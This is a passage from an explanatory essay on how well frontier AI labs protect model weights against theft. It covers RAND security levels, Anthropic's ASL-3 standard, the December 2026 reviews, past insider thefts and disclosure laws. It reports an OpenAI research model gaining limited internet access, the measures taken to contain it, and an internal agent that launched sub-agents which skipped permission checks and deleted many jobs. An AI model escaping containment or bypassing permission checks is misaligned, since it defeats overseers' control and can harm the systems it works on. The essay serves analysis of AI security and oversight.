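The models have become far more capable than Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic first activated the standard. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 while still taking only ASL-3 precautions. Mythos 5 and the more widely available Claude Fable 5 have the same weights. Fable has additional filters that block dangerous requests, but these run alongside the model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos without the filters.

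### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every one it covered commits the developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. Some policies identify those thieves more clearly than others.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is unusual in referring directly to RAND's scale. Its September 2025 version recommended protection roughly at SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations do not show which level Google has reached.

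In August 2025 xAI said its security was enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The phrase covers criminals and activists but not states, and it is unclear whether it includes xAI's own engineers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for models with "High" capabilities. It listed types of controls, including regular outside audits, but did not tie them to a RAND level. In its framework of February 2025, Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could therefore leave out a protection it judged too expensive without breaking this promise.

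More recently, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran runs its corporate security. The company has divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

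Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Before its stock market listing, it told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure its employees. Its ASL-3 security standard does not aim to protect against insiders compromised by states, although Anthropic considers that threat real enough to warn investors about.

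### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Some reports made the result sound worse. For example, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies below SL3, rather than at or just below it.

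Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said that this was well below what a company needs against a state as capable as China, and that she and others had been warning about it for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks of their models, and that governments should require them to do more.

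Anthropic disputed how the assessments were described and said RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the precise rating, but it does little to answer the main warning, because in August Anthropic had itself excluded the most capable state attackers.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not independently verify the report. OpenAI had told the Financial Times, for an investigation ten days earlier, that it took protecting its technology, data and people "seriously and as a matter of national importance", but did not name any attacker it could stop.

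The rating is plausible. Earlier in 2026, attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also put frontier companies at roughly SL3. A rating just below SL3 would fit what Anthropic says about itself. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to the weights, so Anthropic could fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

### The 2026 pauses

On 30 November, a few days before the story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, will now start in January 2027 at the earliest, and Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic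 and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

Six weeks is long enough to fix known weaknesses, such as an exception to a rule or a system without proper monitoring, but probably too short to move up a security level. Even the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for reaching SL5 assumes years of earlier preparation. The delay by itself also doesn't protect existing models, because their weights stay on Anthropic's machines, where a thief could take them in the meantime.

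OpenAI's pauses had a different cause. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing that isolation. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

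OpenAI introduced these measures to keep a model from escaping, but some would also hinder a thief. An intruder needs an internet connection to send weights out over the internet, and OpenAI has removed that connection from training. The models that serve customers still need a connection, however, and removing it would not have stopped Williams, who carried Trenchant's exploits out on a drive.

### Past attackers under these claims

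Suppose each past attacker had targeted an AI company's weights instead, starting with access comparable to what they had at the real victim.

| Attacker | Anthropic's ASL-3 | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, at Gamma Group and Hacking Team | Covered, as an activist | Covered |
| Cellebrite's hacker | Covered, if no state was involved | Covered, if no state was involved |
| Isakov, a programmer at NSO | Excluded, as an insider with access | Covered |
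| Schulte, a developer at the CIA | Excluded, as an insider with access | Covered |
| Williams, general manager of Trenchant | Excluded, as an insider with access | Covered |
| Russian foreign intelligence, at FireEye | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| The three researchers who broke into OpenAI | Covered | Covered |

The Russian operation is hard to classify under ASL-3 because it was broad at first and then targeted. The intruders sent hidden code to thousands of organisations through a routine update, then chose their victims carefully and looked for particular information. Anthropic would presumably count this as a targeted state attack.

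ASL-3 thus doesn't cover any of the three employees convicted of stealing hacking tools from their employers. This may overstate the standard's weakness, because NSO gave Isakov access he didn't need. If an AI company kept a similar programmer away from the weights, he would be a basic insider, whom the standard covers. How much the exclusion matters depends on how many people can get access to the weights, including people at cloud providers.

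Coverage also doesn't guarantee protection. The three researchers had few resources, and any of these companies would want to stop attackers like them. They still reached OpenAI's private source code, though not, as far as anyone knows, its weights.

The Williams case also shows a problem with claims that separate states from other attackers. Williams was not working for a state, but a state that bought from Operation Zero could have obtained Trenchant's tools without attacking Trenchant. If a company can stop criminals but not its own senior staff, a state that cannot hack the company may need only a broker and enough money.

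### Why a company's own rating is weak evidence

A company that rates its own security also decides what the rating covers. Anthropic changed which insiders its standard covered in the same month it first applied the standard. The change may have made the standard a more accurate description of the company's protections, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

A company can also overlook part of its own systems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic missed the platforms on which outside contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For nearly a year, about 50,000 people had used those platforms without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later raised its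 rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

That mistake concerned misuse and didn't expose any weights, but an assessment of weight security can fail the same way if it leaves out systems that people have forgotten. Cellebrite had an old backup on a web server, and Hacking Team had an appliance that only one person still used.

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. No one obtained any weights, but Anthropic's monitoring had not detected the access, just as surveillance vendors failed to detect most of the thefts from their systems.

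Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff is also incomplete. The August report describes an employee whose AI use the company was not recording. The employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, a disruption that a thief who only copied files would not have caused.

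Anthropic published all this itself, and a company that disclosed less might look more secure. Anthropic gains little by telling investors and customers that a state could probably steal its weights, so that admission deserves more trust than its reassuring description of the ten controls.

### What an outside review can and cannot show

Anthropic has some outside checks, but none is known to have tested its current protection of weights in depth. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated AI research. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a whole risk report. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi urged it to do so next time.

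Reviewers with access to a system can find vulnerabilities that they could not find by reading a policy. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to ai.rud.is.

If RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems, it would have had to rely on evidence such as interviews, public documents and known incidents. These can show that an important protection is missing, but they are much less useful for checking whether a port really rejects a drive or whether the limit on outgoing data covers every connection. The review could miss good protections that the company keeps secret or weaknesses it doesn't know about, so the real security level might be higher or lower than the rating.

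The most convincing evidence for an SL3 claim would be a report from the kind of red team SL3 requires, stating which systems the company had put off limits to the team. The CIA's development network had passed certification before Schulte stole from it, so even an official inspection may not be enough if it mainly checks that the required rules exist.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers, among other topics, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. Developers must not make materially false statements about whether they follow the framework. The law does not set a minimum security level or require an outside audit. Companies may redact details for security reasons but must give some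 justification.

The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts if it results in death or injury, so a company might have no duty under this provision to report a theft that had not yet harmed anyone. The law would probably also have allowed OpenAI not to report the 2023 break-in at its staff forum, since the hacker is not known to have taken weights.

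The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that follow it must define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. The reports go to regulators, so the public may not see them.

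Stock market rules may matter more than either law for public disclosure. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed American company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and the theft of its best model would very likely be material. Listed companies must also say each year whether they use outside assessors for cyber risks, but need not disclose what the assessors found.

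Anthropic has argued that Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic AI risks unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic proposes. Stronger reporting duties would still depend on someone noticing a theft, so under any of these rules Trenchant would have had nothing to report for the first 30 months.
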